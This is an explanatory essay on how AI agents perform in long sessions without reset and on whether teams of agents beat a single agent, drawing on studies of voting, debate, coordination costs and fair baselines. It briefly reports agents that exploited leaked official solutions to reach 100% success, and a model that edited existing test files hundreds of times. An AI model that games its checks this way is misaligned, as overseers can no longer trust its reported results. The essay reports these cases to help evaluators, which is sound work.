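Most users leave a session open and ask for one thing after another, without arranging their work so that an agent can learn from it. *No Reset* (Froger, Bettini and colleagues, 2026), a study from Meta, tested agents under these conditions by removing the reset between tasks in two existing benchmarks. In GAIA2, an assistant handles email, contacts and calendars on a simulated phone, with up to 20 tasks in a session. In SWE-Bench Pro, a coding agent fixes up to 40 problems in one software project. The tasks and graders were unchanged, so the researchers could compare every result with one from a fresh session.

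All three models wrote between 20% and 60% fewer output tokens in the long sessions. On the coding tasks, they also opened about a quarter to a third fewer files before making changes, presumably because they already had information about the project. The cost of the sessions doesn't fall by as much, because the model has to process a much longer history at every step.

Keeping the session open didn't improve average accuracy over the three sets of tasks. Accuracy fell by 0.3 percentage points for GPT-5.4 and 1.7 for Opus 4.6, both small enough to be noise, and by 5.9 for DeepSeek V4 Pro. On the coding tasks, DeepSeek scored about as well as the other two in fresh sessions, but in long sessions it made broad changes early and edited existing test files 542 times, compared with 56 times in fresh ones.

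An agent can become less consistent in long sessions even when its average score barely changes. On the coding tasks, GPT-5.4 averaged 53.8% in fresh sessions and 53.6% in long ones, and in both it solved 60.2% of the tasks at least once in three runs. But the share it solved in all three runs (pass^3) fell from 44.5% to 36.9%. This is probably because each long run builds up a different history, and a task that succeeds after one history can fail after another. Pass^k, the share of tasks solved in all k runs, fell in eight of the nine combinations of model and task set. Froger and colleagues give no margins of error for these figures, but chance alone is unlikely to explain a decline in eight of nine cases.

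An agent that reuses its own programs can save effort but lose accuracy. On a GAIA2 task, one agent needed to search the user's contacts, which the phone returns ten at a time. It wrote a short program that fetched them in batches and stopped at 130. The program stayed in its home folder, and the agent reused it on later tasks without checking whether 130 was still enough. Other agents wrote programs that continued until they had fetched every contact.

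Froger and colleagues found 1,574 task runs in which agents used programs of this general kind. Agents succeeded in 77.2% of the runs where the program had a fixed limit and 86.7% of those where it checked for completeness. The comparison doesn't adjust for the model or the task, so part of the difference may come from better models writing better programs.

The coding agents did worse with a larger context window. With room for a million tokens instead of 200,000, they could keep nearly everything they had read and done, but GPT-5.4 scored 4.3 points below its fresh-session score, Opus 4.6 scored 7.1 points below and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 15.1 points below. Information lost in compaction therefore can't be the main cause of the decline.

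Length alone may not be the cause either, because padding the input made little difference in the experiments on written lessons. A real history also changes how an agent works, and with the larger window the agents cut their effort even further. This change in behavior could also explain why plain history did so well in Continual Learning Bench, where it contained a pattern that the agent needed. The history here mostly contained reasons to skip steps.

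Experience can also teach an agent to cheat. In a pilot run that Froger and colleagues excluded from their results, a setup mistake gave the coding agents access to the official solutions. The agents discovered this during the first tasks and reached 100% success by the third. Agents in fresh sessions never found the solutions. By the formula for gain, the agents had learned a great deal from experience, so a large gain should prompt someone to read the transcripts.

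### Training a model inside long sessions

Froger and colleagues suspected that models handle long sessions badly because their training consists mostly of single tasks. They therefore developed sequential reinforcement learning (Seq-RL) and applied it to Muse Glimmer-30B, a small model from Meta. Unlike the notes and scripts described so far, Seq-RL changes the model's weights.

Training starts from a saved session of roughly 100,000 tokens in which an earlier copy of the model has worked through a series of phone tasks, failing about three quarters of them. The new copy has to continue from there with six more tasks. It makes eight separate attempts at the six. The reward for task $i$ combines its own result $r_i$ with the average result of the tasks that follow:

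$$R_i = 0.85\,r_i + 0.15\cdot\frac{1}{6-i}\sum_{j=i+1}^{6} r_j \quad (i<6), \qquad R_6 = r_6.$$

If the model completes the first task perfectly and three of the remaining five, the reward for the first task is 0.85 + 0.15 × 0.6 = 0.94. If it leaves a faulty script that makes it fail all five, the reward is 0.85.

The method worked well on the coding benchmark, even though the training contained no software tasks. Froger and colleagues also tried each part of the method separately, which gives these success rates:

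| Training | Fresh sessions | One long session | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the original model | 45.8% | 25.6% | −20.2 points |
| Single tasks | 46.3% | 24.4% | −21.9 points |
| Single tasks, each after a long history | 47.6% | 41.3% | −6.3 points |
| Six-task sequences without a long history | 47.6% | 36.9% | −10.7 points |
| Seq-RL, which has both | 48.0% | 42.0% | −6.0 points |

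Training on single tasks didn't help in long sessions. Adding a long history to that training produced most of the recovery, with results nearly as good as the full method's. Training on six-task sequences mainly shortened the model's output, by 21% to 41% compared with training on single tasks after a long history. Counting later tasks in the reward added only a small benefit.

In long sessions, the model also ran tests more often after Seq-RL, in 2.7 steps per coding task instead of about 1.1. It still wrote about half as much as it did in fresh sessions.

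Seq-RL recovered some of the accuracy that the model had been losing in long sessions. Even after training, the model scored six points lower in a long session than in a fresh one, so its earlier work on the same project still did more harm than good. The method has been tried on only one model of this size, and Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 had much less lost accuracy to recover.

### One model in four comparisons

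Much of the apparent conflict between the results comes from differences between the tasks. All four stateful-versus-reset comparisons included GPT-5.4, so its results show how much the outcome can vary when the model stays the same.

| Comparison | What earlier work offered | Effect of keeping it on GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|
| PAST-Bench | Facts and rules the later task depended on | Score rose from 0.51 to 0.75 |
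| Continual Learning Bench | A hidden pattern to work out | 20.1% of the headroom |
| Continual AutoResearch | Code and methods for related problems | Final score up 0.2 points out of 100 |
| No Reset | General familiarity with a project or a phone | Average accuracy down 0.3 points |

The harness also varied, so the table doesn't perfectly isolate the type of task, but the order makes sense. Kept experience improved the result when it supplied something the agent could not easily find out again. It saved effort but barely changed the average when the agent could work everything out within the task.

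The value of kept experience depends on what the user needs. An agent that has built a forecasting model before helps someone who needs a usable one in eight minutes, but offers little extra to someone who can wait half an hour. A user who hands over the same kind of coding job every day might prefer fresh sessions, because GPT-5.4 saved a little effort with kept experience but the share of tasks it solved every time fell by nearly eight points. Only No Reset reports this measure of consistency, so similar losses may have gone unnoticed in the other comparisons.

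The effect of the model itself is harder to predict. Sonnet 4.6 gained more than the stronger Opus models in both Continual Learning Bench and Continual AutoResearch, which suggests that weaker models gain more from experience. If so, the gains may shrink with newer models such as GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5, which none of the four comparisons included. But weaker models can also lose more, as Muse Glimmer-30B did when its success rate fell by 20 points in long sessions. Scores on single tasks don't reliably predict the effect either. Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored within four points of each other on separate coding tasks, but one of them gets worse when the session stays open.

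## What counts as collaboration between agents

A developer can put several agents on a job at once instead of giving one agent more experience. The term for this in products and papers is "multi-agent system", and it covers at least four arrangements. Suppose a company is deciding whether to buy a smaller rival and has a folder of documents to review.

| Arrangement | In the example | What one agent could do instead |
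|---|---|---|
| Independent attempts with a vote | Five agents each read everything and answer yes or no, and a program counts the answers | Answer five times in fresh sessions |
| Division into parts | One agent reads the accounts, another the contracts and a third the customer reviews | Read them in turn, more slowly, if they fit in its context window |
| Debate or review | One agent drafts a recommendation and another criticizes it | Draft it, then criticize it under a second prompt |
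| Joint work | The buyer's agent and the rival's agent each see only their own company's files and have to question each other | Nothing equivalent, unless someone gives it both sets of files |

Only joint work inherently requires more than one agent. In the other three arrangements, the agents often run on the same model, so a single agent using that model could fill every role.

In *Rethinking the Value of Multi-Agent Workflow* (2026), a single model keeps one conversation and takes on each role in turn, with the role's instructions added when that agent would have taken over. The paper proves that this produces the same transcripts as the team, with the same probabilities, under three conditions. The tools must always give the same result for the same input, the choice of who acts next must depend only on the visible conversation and tool results, and any random choices the model makes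 must match. The result holds because both setups send the same text to the same model at every step.

Real teams often don't meet that description, since each agent has its own history and sees only what the others send it. In the paper's experiments with GPT-4o mini, the single agent kept the whole conversation. On workflows from one automatic design method, it scored within two points of the team on five of six benchmarks. On the sixth, a set of factual questions, it scored 3.7 points lower but, by the paper's estimate, cost about a third as much because it could reuse earlier computation.

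Separate histories can still be useful, because a reviewer that hasn't seen how the author reached a conclusion may catch a mistake that the author would repeat. The reviewer in Skill∞ works this way. But a harness can get the same effect from one model by opening a fresh session with a new prompt, and whether that session counts as a second agent is mostly a question of terminology.

### Voting and shared mistakes

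Suppose three agents each answer a yes-or-no question correctly 70% of the time, and their errors are independent. The majority is right if all three are right or exactly two are:

$$0.7^3 + 3 \times 0.7^2 \times 0.3 = 0.343 + 0.441 = 0.784.$$

So the vote raises accuracy from 70% to 78.4%. That is far below the 97.3% chance that at least one of the three agents is right, because a vote, unlike a test suite, can't identify a correct answer that only one agent gives. If the agents always make identical errors, accuracy stays at 70%. If they give identical answers on half the questions and err independently on the other half, the majority is right 74.2% of the time.

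A vote can also lower accuracy. When three agents independently answer a yes-or-no question and each has only a 40% chance of being right, the majority is right 35.2% of the time.

With more than two possible answers, the right one needs only to be the most common. Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *Debate or Vote*, prove a limit on how often the vote can be wrong in this case. Let $K$ be the number of possible answers, $N$ the number of independent voters, and $\Delta$ the lead of the right answer's probability over the runner-up's. If $N > K/\Delta^2$, then

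$$P(\text{vote is wrong}) \le e^{-\left(\Delta\sqrt{N/K}\,-\,1\right)^2}.$$

For two answers with probabilities of 70% and 30%, a vote among 100 agents is right at least 96.5% of the time, but this lower bound doesn't apply to votes among fewer than 13 agents. As the number of agents grows, the chance of a wrong result approaches zero.

The same reasoning shows why adding copies of one model eventually stops helping. When the model's most likely answer to a question is wrong, more copies make that answer more certain to win the vote. With enough copies, accuracy levels off at the share of questions on which the model's most likely answer is right. A different model may tend to make different mistakes, so adding it can raise that limit.

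*Understanding Agent Scaling in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems via Diversity* (Yang, Qu and colleagues, 2026) compared copies of one model with teams whose agents had different personas (such as "careful logician"), different models, or both. It used three small models and seven sets of questions. Teams of copies stopped improving at about four agents. Sixteen copies averaged 65.3% with voting, while two agents that differed in both model and persona scored 67.7%.

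That last comparison is weaker evidence for diversity than it looks. When two models agree, their joint answer is the one each would have given alone, so voting can help only through how ties are broken. If ties are broken at random, the pair's accuracy is exactly the average of its members' accuracies, however different their errors are. Unless the tie-breaking was unusually effective, the pair probably beat the baseline, which averages all three models, because its two members were more accurate than that average. The three models may differ a lot in accuracy. On an overlapping set of benchmarks, Choi and colleagues measured one of them at 72% and another at 62%.

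Larger teams of different models peaked at 76.9% with voting, compared with 65.5% for teams of copies of the same model. Some of that gain could come from different models' errors canceling out, but the baseline is again an average across the three models rather than the score of the best one.

Yang and colleagues also propose a way to estimate how many independent sources of evidence a team has without knowing the right answers. They convert each agent's output into a vector, compute the similarity between every pair, and scale the resulting matrix so that its eigenvalues $\lambda_j$ add up to 1. The effective number of channels is

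$$K^* = 2^{H}, \qquad H=-\sum_j \lambda_j\log_2\lambda_j.$$

Two agents with unrelated outputs give a $K^*$ of 2. If the similarity between their outputs is 0.9, the eigenvalues are 0.95 and 0.05, and $K^*$ is 1.22.

On a set of school science questions, fully varied teams had a $K^*$ of 1.52 and a voting accuracy of 87.5%, compared with 1.20 and 81.3% for teams of copies. Personas alone raised $K^*$ to 1.35 but accuracy by only 0.2 points, while mixing models raised $K^*$ to just 1.25 but accuracy by 2.5 points. An agent told to act as a logician words its answer differently but has the same knowledge as the other copies.

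### Why debate may add little to a vote

In a debate, agents answer a question, read each other's answers and then revise their own. Choi and colleagues model an agent's belief as a set of counts. An agent that starts with a count of 7 for the right answer and 3 for a wrong one has a 70% belief in the right answer. It then sees five answers, including its own, and adds them to the counts. Its belief rises to 11/15, or 73%, if four are right and falls to 10/15, or 67%, if three are. When all five agents start with the same 70% belief, an average of 3.5 answers will be right, which leaves the expected belief at 10.5/15, or exactly 70%.

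Under these assumptions, debate moves individual groups toward the right or the wrong answer but doesn't improve the average agent. (Mathematicians call such a process a martingale.) However, agents in this model count the other agents' answers without judging their arguments, which is the main thing debate is supposed to add. If agents could reliably tell a good argument from a bad one, right answers would carry more weight and the average belief in the right answer would rise.

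The small models in the experiments don't seem to have managed this, since their average accuracy stayed roughly flat from round to round. When five copies of Qwen2.5-7B each read all the others' answers, their final vote was 73.8% accurate after two rounds of debate and 70.5% accurate after five. Accuracy probably fell because the agents came to agree with each other, which left fewer independent errors for the vote to cancel.

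Debate worked much better when the researchers froze an agent's answer as soon as it was right. The vote then reached 82.9% accuracy after five rounds. This method needs an answer key, which nobody has in practice, but a test suite or a proof checker can partly replace it, as tests did for Reflexion.

### Who sends what to whom

Controlled studies need a fixed description of each team. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compares a single agent with four kinds of team. Two have an orchestrator, an agent that divides the task, assigns the parts and combines the results. The table counts message deliveries between agents in a single round, with four working agents plus an orchestrator where there is one.

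| Architecture | Who sends what to whom | Messages per round |
|---|---|---|
| Single | One agent does everything | 0 |
| Independent | Each agent sends its result to a final step that joins them | 4 |
| Centralized | The orchestrator sends out four assignments and gets four results back | 8 |
| Decentralized | Each agent sends its findings to the other three | 12 |
| Hybrid | As in a centralized team, plus some direct messages between agents | 8, plus up to 12 |

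With eight working agents, the centralized team needs 16 messages per round and the decentralized team 56. Kim and colleagues' formulas instead give four exchanges per round for both teams of four, apparently because they count a round trip or a message to everyone as one exchange. The total also depends on the number of rounds, which in their experiments was up to five for a centralized team and three for a decentralized one.

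In "independent" teams, the final step joins the agents' outputs without comparing them or taking a vote, so one agent's error goes straight into the result. A poor score for this architecture is therefore not evidence against voting, although the name could suggest that it is.

Two cases from the study show when dividing a task makes sense. To analyze a merger, one agent looked at news and regulation, another at company filings and a third at the effect on operations, and the orchestrator combined their findings. The agents could work separately because none needed another's results to start. In a Minecraft task, by contrast, a single agent made a stone wall by looking up the recipe, placing the blocks and crafting the wall. The team assigned the recipe, the inventory and the crafting to three different agents, but only the crafting agent's work was necessary. Teams did far better than one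 agent on the financial tasks and far worse on the Minecraft ones.

Messages also lose information. Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, state this as an inequality. Let $Y$ be the right answer, $C$ everything a single agent has in front of it, and $M$ the messages that a team derives from $C$. Then

$$I(Y;C) \ge I(Y;M),$$

where $I$ measures how much one thing reveals about another. Anyone who can work out the answer from a summary could also work it out from the full text, by writing the summary first. A team that passes summaries therefore can't beat a single agent that has all the material and uses it perfectly.

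Real models don't use their input perfectly. When Tran and Kiela replaced 30% of the input's tokens with random ones, the single agent still did better than a team that worked in steps, but at 70% the team did better. The inequality also assumes that one agent could have had all the material. If the documents don't fit in any context window, or each agent has to search for its own, there may be no single agent to compare the team with.

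### How much time a team can save

A team can be worth having for its speed even if it does no better work. The limit depends on how much of the job has to happen in order. If a share $p$ of the work can be split among $s$ agents and the rest can't, Amdahl's law gives the greatest possible speed-up:

$$S = \frac{1}{(1-p) + p/s}.$$

Suppose a job takes one agent ten hours, and half of it can be split among several agents. Ten agents finish that half in 30 minutes, but the other half still takes five hours, so the speed-up is 10/5.5, or about 1.8. Even with a thousand agents, the speed-up stays below 2.

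Engineers derived the law for computers that share a workload. *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems* (Mieczkowski, Collins and colleagues, 2026) tested it on teams of up to five agents with 20 small programming tasks to complete. In one version nearly all the tasks were independent, in another half of them formed a chain, and in a third most depended on each other. For five agents, the law limits the speed-up to 3.6, 1.7 and 1.2 times, respectively.

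When the researchers assigned the tasks in advance, the speed-ups followed the predicted order. On the most divisible work, teams generally fell short of the limit, although Claude Sonnet 4.6 on its own did not fall significantly below it.

In a second experiment, the agents chose their own tasks and coordinated by message. This is closer to joint work, since each agent had to take account of what the others were doing. The median speed-up was 0.88, compared with 1.36 when tasks were assigned, so the typical team in this experiment was slower than a single agent.

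The self-organizing teams lost time when two agents edited the same file at once and one silently overwrote the other's work. Agents also rewrote files that a teammate had finished, or started on a function before the code it depended on existed. The median run had 19 failed tests along the way, compared with four when tasks were assigned. Agents also spent more rounds exchanging messages without completing anything, and the number of messages grew with team size. These teams had no clear protocol for claiming work, so a better harness might prevent many of the conflicts.

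Agents did spend less time waiting when they chose their own tasks. With fixed assignments, a slow agent holds up every agent that needs its results. In a self-organizing team, a faster agent can take over work that no agent has started. The slowest agent in a round typically finished 1.4 seconds after the average in self-organizing teams, compared with 2.6 seconds in the other teams.

Teams also use more tokens to finish faster. On the least divisible tasks, teams with assigned work used 5.8 times as many tokens as one agent, on average, and finished only 1.13 times as fast.

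### Three fair baselines

A claim that a team beats one agent depends on which agent, and on how much that agent could spend. Three baselines test different explanations for a team's success:

- one agent with the team's whole budget, in case the gain comes from extra computation
- the best member working alone, in case the others add nothing
- a simple vote among agents that never communicate, in case the messages add nothing

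Tran and Kiela set the same limit on reasoning tokens for a single agent and for each team, but an agent doesn't have to use all of it. In one test with Gemini 2.5 Flash, the single agent used about half as many tokens as the team. It still did better overall, so the mismatch strengthens their case.

Kim and colleagues' study is less clear about budgets. They say they matched the total number of iterations, but the settings they list allow a single agent ten and a centralized team up to 45 (three working agents with three iterations each per round, for up to five rounds). If the teams did get more iterations, the extra computation may explain some of their gains, and it makes their losses look even worse.

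*Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?* (2026) uses a stricter method, counting every token the team's agents produce, including hidden reasoning, tool requests and messages to other agents. When the budget runs low, the team receives a notice to wrap up, and when too little remains for a typical model call, the run ends. The study reports the tokens that agents read but doesn't count them toward the limit. A team whose four members all read the same long contract can therefore stay within its budget and still cost much more.

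A team that mixes models should be compared with its best member. Suppose one agent is right 90% of the time and two others 60%, with independent errors. Their majority is right 79.2% of the time, which beats the average member's 70% but loses to the best one. *Rethinking the Value of Multi-Agent Workflow* reports a similar pattern on a reading test, where a team that mixed GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku scored 85.5, an all-GPT team 83.1 and an all-Claude team 86.8. Kim and colleagues found that centralized teams of mixed models scored 12.6 points lower on average than teams of only the stronger model. For a fair comparison, the experimenter should pick the best member on separate tasks, because the agent that does best on the test itself was probably a little lucky.

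The debates among copies of Qwen2.5-7B show how a team can beat one baseline and lose to another:

| Setup | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| One agent, one answer | 72.1% |
| Five agents, two rounds of debate | 73.8% |
| Five agents, simple vote | 76.9% |

The third row shows that the agents would have done better voting without reading each other's answers. The vote also needed only five answers per question, compared with 15 for the debate. With only the first two rows, a paper could report that debate works.

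Even a comparison with equal computation may not show whether collaboration helped. *Scalability of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems for Scientific Code Generation* reports that a pair of agents running DeepSeek-V3, one writing code and one criticizing it, outperformed the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 with equal computation. This result is useful for choosing between the two, but it doesn't show that the critic helped more than extra attempts by DeepSeek-V3 would have, because the two setups used different models.

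Voting requires answers that a program can count, so it doesn't suit a report or a long piece of software. For code, a test suite can replace the vote.

Joint work needs another comparison. In the takeover example, one agent with both companies' files might well do better than two agents that have to question each other, but the rival won't hand over its files. Running the same two agents again with the messages turned off would show whether the questions help.

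## When a team of agents beats one agent

Whether a team does better depends heavily on the task, as Kim and colleagues found when they ran nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on six benchmarks. The strongest models were GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Each model worked alone and in four kinds of team, with the same tools and prompts. One model was no longer available for two of the benchmarks, which leaves 260 combinations. (Early summaries of the study mention 180 combinations and four benchmarks, the figures from its first version.)

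The table compares one agent with centralized teams, which have an orchestrator, and independent teams, whose agents never communicate.

| Task | One agent | Centralized team | Independent team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | 63.1% | about 55% |
| Web research | 31.8% | 31.9% | about 21% |
| Office tasks with many tools | 62.9% | 62.1% | about 56% |
| Software bugs | 52.2% | 50.6% | 44.4% |
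| Command-line work | 34.4% | 27.8% | 35.0% |
| Crafting in Minecraft | 56.8% | 28.2% | 17.0% |

The study's headline figures are a gain of 80.8% for centralized teams on financial analysis and a loss of 70.0% for independent teams in Minecraft. These are relative changes, equivalent to a gain of 28 percentage points and a loss of 40. Averaged over all teams and tasks, the relative change is −0.3%, so a developer who chose a team without considering the task should expect no gain.

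Decentralized teams, whose agents write directly to each other, did best on web research (34.7%) and office tasks (66.4%), but they beat one agent by only about three points on each. The figures for software bugs and command-line work come from 20 tasks per combination, so a single combination's score could be off by about 20 points. The results for finance and Minecraft are much more reliable, because the differences are large and every kind of team changed the score in the same direction.

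Kim and colleagues say that teams and single agents used the same number of reasoning tokens, 4,800 per attempt on average, but their efficiency figures imply that centralized teams used about three times as many as single agents. Across all tasks, these teams succeeded about as often as single agents (46.3% against 46.6%) but had less than a third as many successes per thousand tokens. This discrepancy adds to the doubts about whether the budgets were equal.

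The study also reports that independent teams amplify errors 17.2 times and centralized teams 4.4 times. These often-quoted figures estimate how much extra work coordination failures cause, based on the tokens in the agents' records, and don't count wrong answers. Independent teams failed only about 1.2 times as often as single agents (63.0% of tasks versus 53.4%). Central checking seems to catch some mistakes, since errors from forgotten facts occurred at a rate of 8.3% in centralized teams and 24.1% in independent ones.

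### Predicting which team to use

Kim and colleagues also fitted a formula that predicts a system's success rate. Its inputs include the model's general ability, the number of tools and agents, how well one agent does on the task, and measures of the team's behavior, such as how many messages the agents send. They tested it by cross-validation, which means fitting the formula to four fifths of the data, predicting the remaining fifth, and repeating this until every fifth has had its turn. If $y_i$ is a real success rate, $\hat y_i$ the prediction and $\bar y$ the average, then

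$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_i (y_i-\hat y_i)^2}{\sum_i (y_i-\bar y)^2}.$$

The formula's $R^2$ was 0.373, on a scale where perfect predictions score 1 and always guessing the average scores about 0. Its typical error was therefore about a fifth smaller than the error from guessing the average ($\sqrt{1-0.373}\approx 0.79$).

Most of that accuracy comes from the simplest inputs. A version that used only the model's ability, the number of tools and the number of agents reached 0.360. All the measures of how teams coordinate added 0.013, far less than the standard deviation of 0.17 across the five rounds of testing.

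The more impressive claim is that the formula picks the best of the five designs for 87% of the combinations left out of the fit. A random choice would be right 20% of the time, and a formula based on ability alone 54%. But the fit included other models on the same benchmarks. If GPT-5 mini does badly in Minecraft teams, it isn't hard to predict that GPT-5 will too. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that success rates are hard to predict for a benchmark that wasn't used in the fit. The 87% is therefore useful to someone trying a new model on familiar work, but not to a company with a new kind of work.

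The study's best-known rule of thumb is that extra agents stop helping once a single agent succeeds more than about 45% of the time. In the formula, the effect of adding agents is proportional to

$$0.040 - 0.236\,P,$$

where $P$ is the single agent's score, measured in standard deviations from the average. The effect reaches zero at $P = 0.040/0.236 \approx 0.17$, which Kim and colleagues convert to a success rate of about 45%. The 0.040 is statistically indistinguishable from zero, so the exact threshold is very uncertain.

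They call diminishing returns their most robust finding, but they seem to have relied on the wrong coefficient. The coefficient that measures diminishing returns, 0.236, does not pass their strictest statistical check. The one that passes shows only that systems of every kind score higher on tasks where a single agent scores higher. Diminishing returns are still plausible, because an agent that already succeeds 95% of the time leaves a team little to improve. But 45% is not a reliable cutoff, since decentralized teams did slightly better than a single agent on the office tasks, where the single agent averaged 63%.

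### Averaging away the expert's answer

A team can also have the right answer and fail to use it. Pappu, El and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back* with a classic exercise from research on human teams, in which the crew of a crashed lunar lander must rank 15 items by importance for survival. They gave one of four small, older models (Claude 3.5 Haiku or GPT-4o mini) the reasoning behind NASA's ranking. The four models discussed the problem for four rounds and then voted. A ranking's error is the total number of places its items are out of position.

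The expert model alone had an average error of 14.8. The team's error was 25.4, although the researchers had told every member who the expert was and instructed them to adopt the expert's ranking and change it only for a clear reason. Human teams usually match their expert once they know who it is. A team of four experts had an error of 16.2, close to that of one expert, so discussion itself did not cause the larger error.

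In the transcripts, members treated the expert's view as one opinion among several. In one discussion, the expert explained that a heating unit should stay low on the list, partly because spacesuits control their own temperature. Another agent acknowledged the point and proposed eighth place as a compromise. Errors were larger in teams whose members compromised more often and smaller in teams whose members deferred to the expert. The gap between team and expert also widened as the team grew from two members to eight.

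Averaging limits the influence of any one member, which hurts the team when a lone dissenter is right and protects it when the dissenter is wrong. Suppose three agents rank an item fifth and a fourth ranks it 13th, so the average is seventh. That is six places off if the fourth agent is an expert and 13th is correct, but only two places off if it is a saboteur and fifth is correct. When Pappu and colleagues gave one member the worst possible ranking and told it to sabotage the team, the results barely got worse.

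They also report that teams scored 6.3% to 41.1% below their best member on five sets of exam questions, "even when told who the expert is", but their detailed results don't support that description.

| Questions | Best single model | Team not told whom to trust | Team told whom to trust | At least one member right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broad knowledge (MMLU Pro) | 86.5% | 86% | 86% | 91.8% |
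| Graduate science (GPQA Diamond) | 78% | 76% | 83% | 88.8% |
| Short facts (SimpleQA) | 52% | 51% | 60% | 62.3% |
| Very hard questions (Humanity's Last Exam) | 29% | 28% | 36% | 47.5% |
| Mathematics (MATH-500) | 73.5% | 63% | 75% | 79% |

The 41.1% comes from Humanity's Last Exam, where a team that had not been told whom to trust scored 28%, compared with 47.5% in the last column. The 47.5% is the share of questions that at least one of the four members got right, not the score of any single member. A team could reach it only by always knowing whom to believe.

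The uninformed teams scored within two points of the best single model on four of the five sets, a difference that could easily be chance with 100 questions per set. They did clearly worse only in mathematics, where two of the four members got barely a third of the questions right on their own. The informed teams beat the best single model on four sets, but the comparison isn't fair because the researchers chose the member to trust on each question by checking who had answered it correctly, which a user can't do.

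The exam results show that a team of unequal models often does about as well as its best member, at several times the cost. The evidence that teams waste expertise comes from the ranking exercises, which used weak models. Newer models may defer to expertise more sensibly, but these experiments can't show that.

### What two agents lose by splitting the information

An expert's knowledge is useful to a team only if it reaches the others intact. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Collaboration Tax*, measured how much gets lost between two agents that each hold half of a problem. They created 32 kinds of puzzle that a model can usually solve alone, such as finding a route through a grid, and divided each one so that neither half was enough. In one condition, a single agent had the whole puzzle and one chance to revise its answer. In the other, two copies of the same model had half each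 and could exchange up to 50 messages. The tax is the difference in average score:

$$\text{tax} = s_{\text{solo}} - s_{\text{pair}}.$$

The weakest of the 11 models lost about half of their solo success rate when they worked in pairs. The loss shrank steadily as models got more capable, and for every model it was largest on spatial puzzles and smallest on constraint-satisfaction puzzles. Two copies of GPT-5 averaged 93.2%, so it lost at most 6.8 percentage points by working as a pair.

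The researchers traced failures to four stages of the conversation. Suppose two agents each see half the walls in a maze:

- an agent describes a wall that neither of them can see on its map
- neither agent asks about the squares it can't see
- they choose a route without first putting the two halves together
- the second agent accepts the route without tracing it through the maze

Most failed conversations went wrong in at least two of these ways. Adding an instruction for each stage to the prompt recovered about 38% (±14 points) of the loss. Without the instruction to check the partner's answer, the others recovered only about 10%. Since prompting helped this much, at least part of the problem was how the agents talked, not whether they could solve the puzzle.

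Replacing one of two GPT-5 agents with the much smaller GPT-4.1 nano lowered the pair's average score by about 18 to 23 points. The mixed pair averaged 70.6% when GPT-5 started the conversation and 75.6% when nano did. Both scores are still closer to that of two GPT-5s than to the 35.2% of two nanos.

The tax is a good reason not to divide a problem that one agent could hold in full. That reason doesn't apply to cases like the takeover, where no single agent can have all the files. The puzzles are artificial and involve only two agents, so the size of the tax could be quite different in ordinary office work or programming.

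### A research team that spends more

Web searches are easier to divide, because several agents can look for different facts without knowing what the others have found. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* describes the team of agents behind Claude's research feature, added in 2025. A lead agent plans the work, starts other agents to search in parallel, and combines what they find. Another agent then adds the citations.

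On Anthropic's internal test, a team of Claude Sonnet 4 searchers led by Claude Opus 4 did 90.2% better than Opus 4 alone. One task was to find the board members of every information-technology company in the S&P 500. The team split up the list and found the answers, while the single agent searched slowly, one step at a time, and failed.

Anthropic compared its team with a single agent, but it doesn't report giving both the same budget. It says agents typically use about four times as many tokens as a chat and teams about 15 times as many, so a team uses nearly four times as many as one agent. It also gives no scores for the internal test. If the 90.2% gain is relative, the single agent could have scored 10% and the team 19%, or the single agent 50% and the team 95%.

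The company says teams work "mainly because they help spend enough tokens to solve the problem". On BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure information online, the number of tokens alone accounted for 80% of the variation in performance. Using questions that require combining several facts, Tran and Kiela likewise concluded that uncounted computation explains many of the reported advantages of teams.

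But a single agent can't always use a larger budget well. Its context window held 200,000 tokens, so a long search would have made it drop earlier material. In a team, each searcher has its own context window and sends back only what matters. A fairer baseline would be one agent with four times the tokens that saves its findings to a file and starts each part of the search in a fresh session. If that agent did as well, the team's remaining advantage would be speed. Anthropic says that running searches in parallel cut the time for complex questions by up to 90%.

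Even here, dividing the work took considerable effort. Early versions started 50 agents for simple questions. After a vague instruction to research the semiconductor shortage, one agent studied the car industry's 2021 chip crisis while two others duplicated each other's research on current supply chains. Anthropic now tells the lead agent to give each searcher a goal, an output format and clear limits, and to use only one agent to look up a simple fact.

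### Small models with tools

A team may also be attractive because its members are cheap. *Can Small Agent Collaboration Beat a Single Big LLM?* studies teams of small models. A conference version, *Can Small Agents Collaborate to Beat a Single Large Language Model?*, describes a design in which one orchestrator directs a few specialized agents that can communicate only in restricted ways. On GAIA, a set of questions that call for tools such as web search, teams of small models beat much larger single models.

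*Can Small Agent Collaboration Beat a Single Big LLM?* (2026) uses a different model for its single-agent baseline, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of working together. The paper also reports that tools produced larger and more consistent gains than having the models reason at length, so some of the teams' success may come from the tools. The most informative comparison would be one small model with all the same tools.

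Reasoning helped one type of small model when only the orchestrator did it, but when every agent reasoned at length, accuracy often fell because the reasoning disrupted tool use. These findings are useful to someone who has to run small models, perhaps to keep data on a local machine, but they don't show whether the team was necessary.

### Teams that keep their experience

If agents need practice to divide work well, a team might improve as it works through many tasks. Wu, Luo and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Scaling Teams or Scaling Time?* with four models on series of 100 coding, research and database tasks. In their system, each agent stores records of its past tasks. After every few tasks, it groups records with similar lessons and writes a general procedure for each group that includes at least two successes. The system also records which agents are good at what. They compared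 this team with the same team without memory.

Each task's combined score is the average of two marks, one for the result and one for how well the agents communicated. On the study's main measure, memory raised scores in 11 of the 12 combinations of model and task type, by 0.3 to 5.9 points out of 100, and lowered them slightly in the other.

That measure is a poor way to detect learning. If $S_i$ is the score on task $i$, it is the average of all the running averages:

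$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left(\frac{1}{t}\sum_{i=1}^{t} S_i\right).$$

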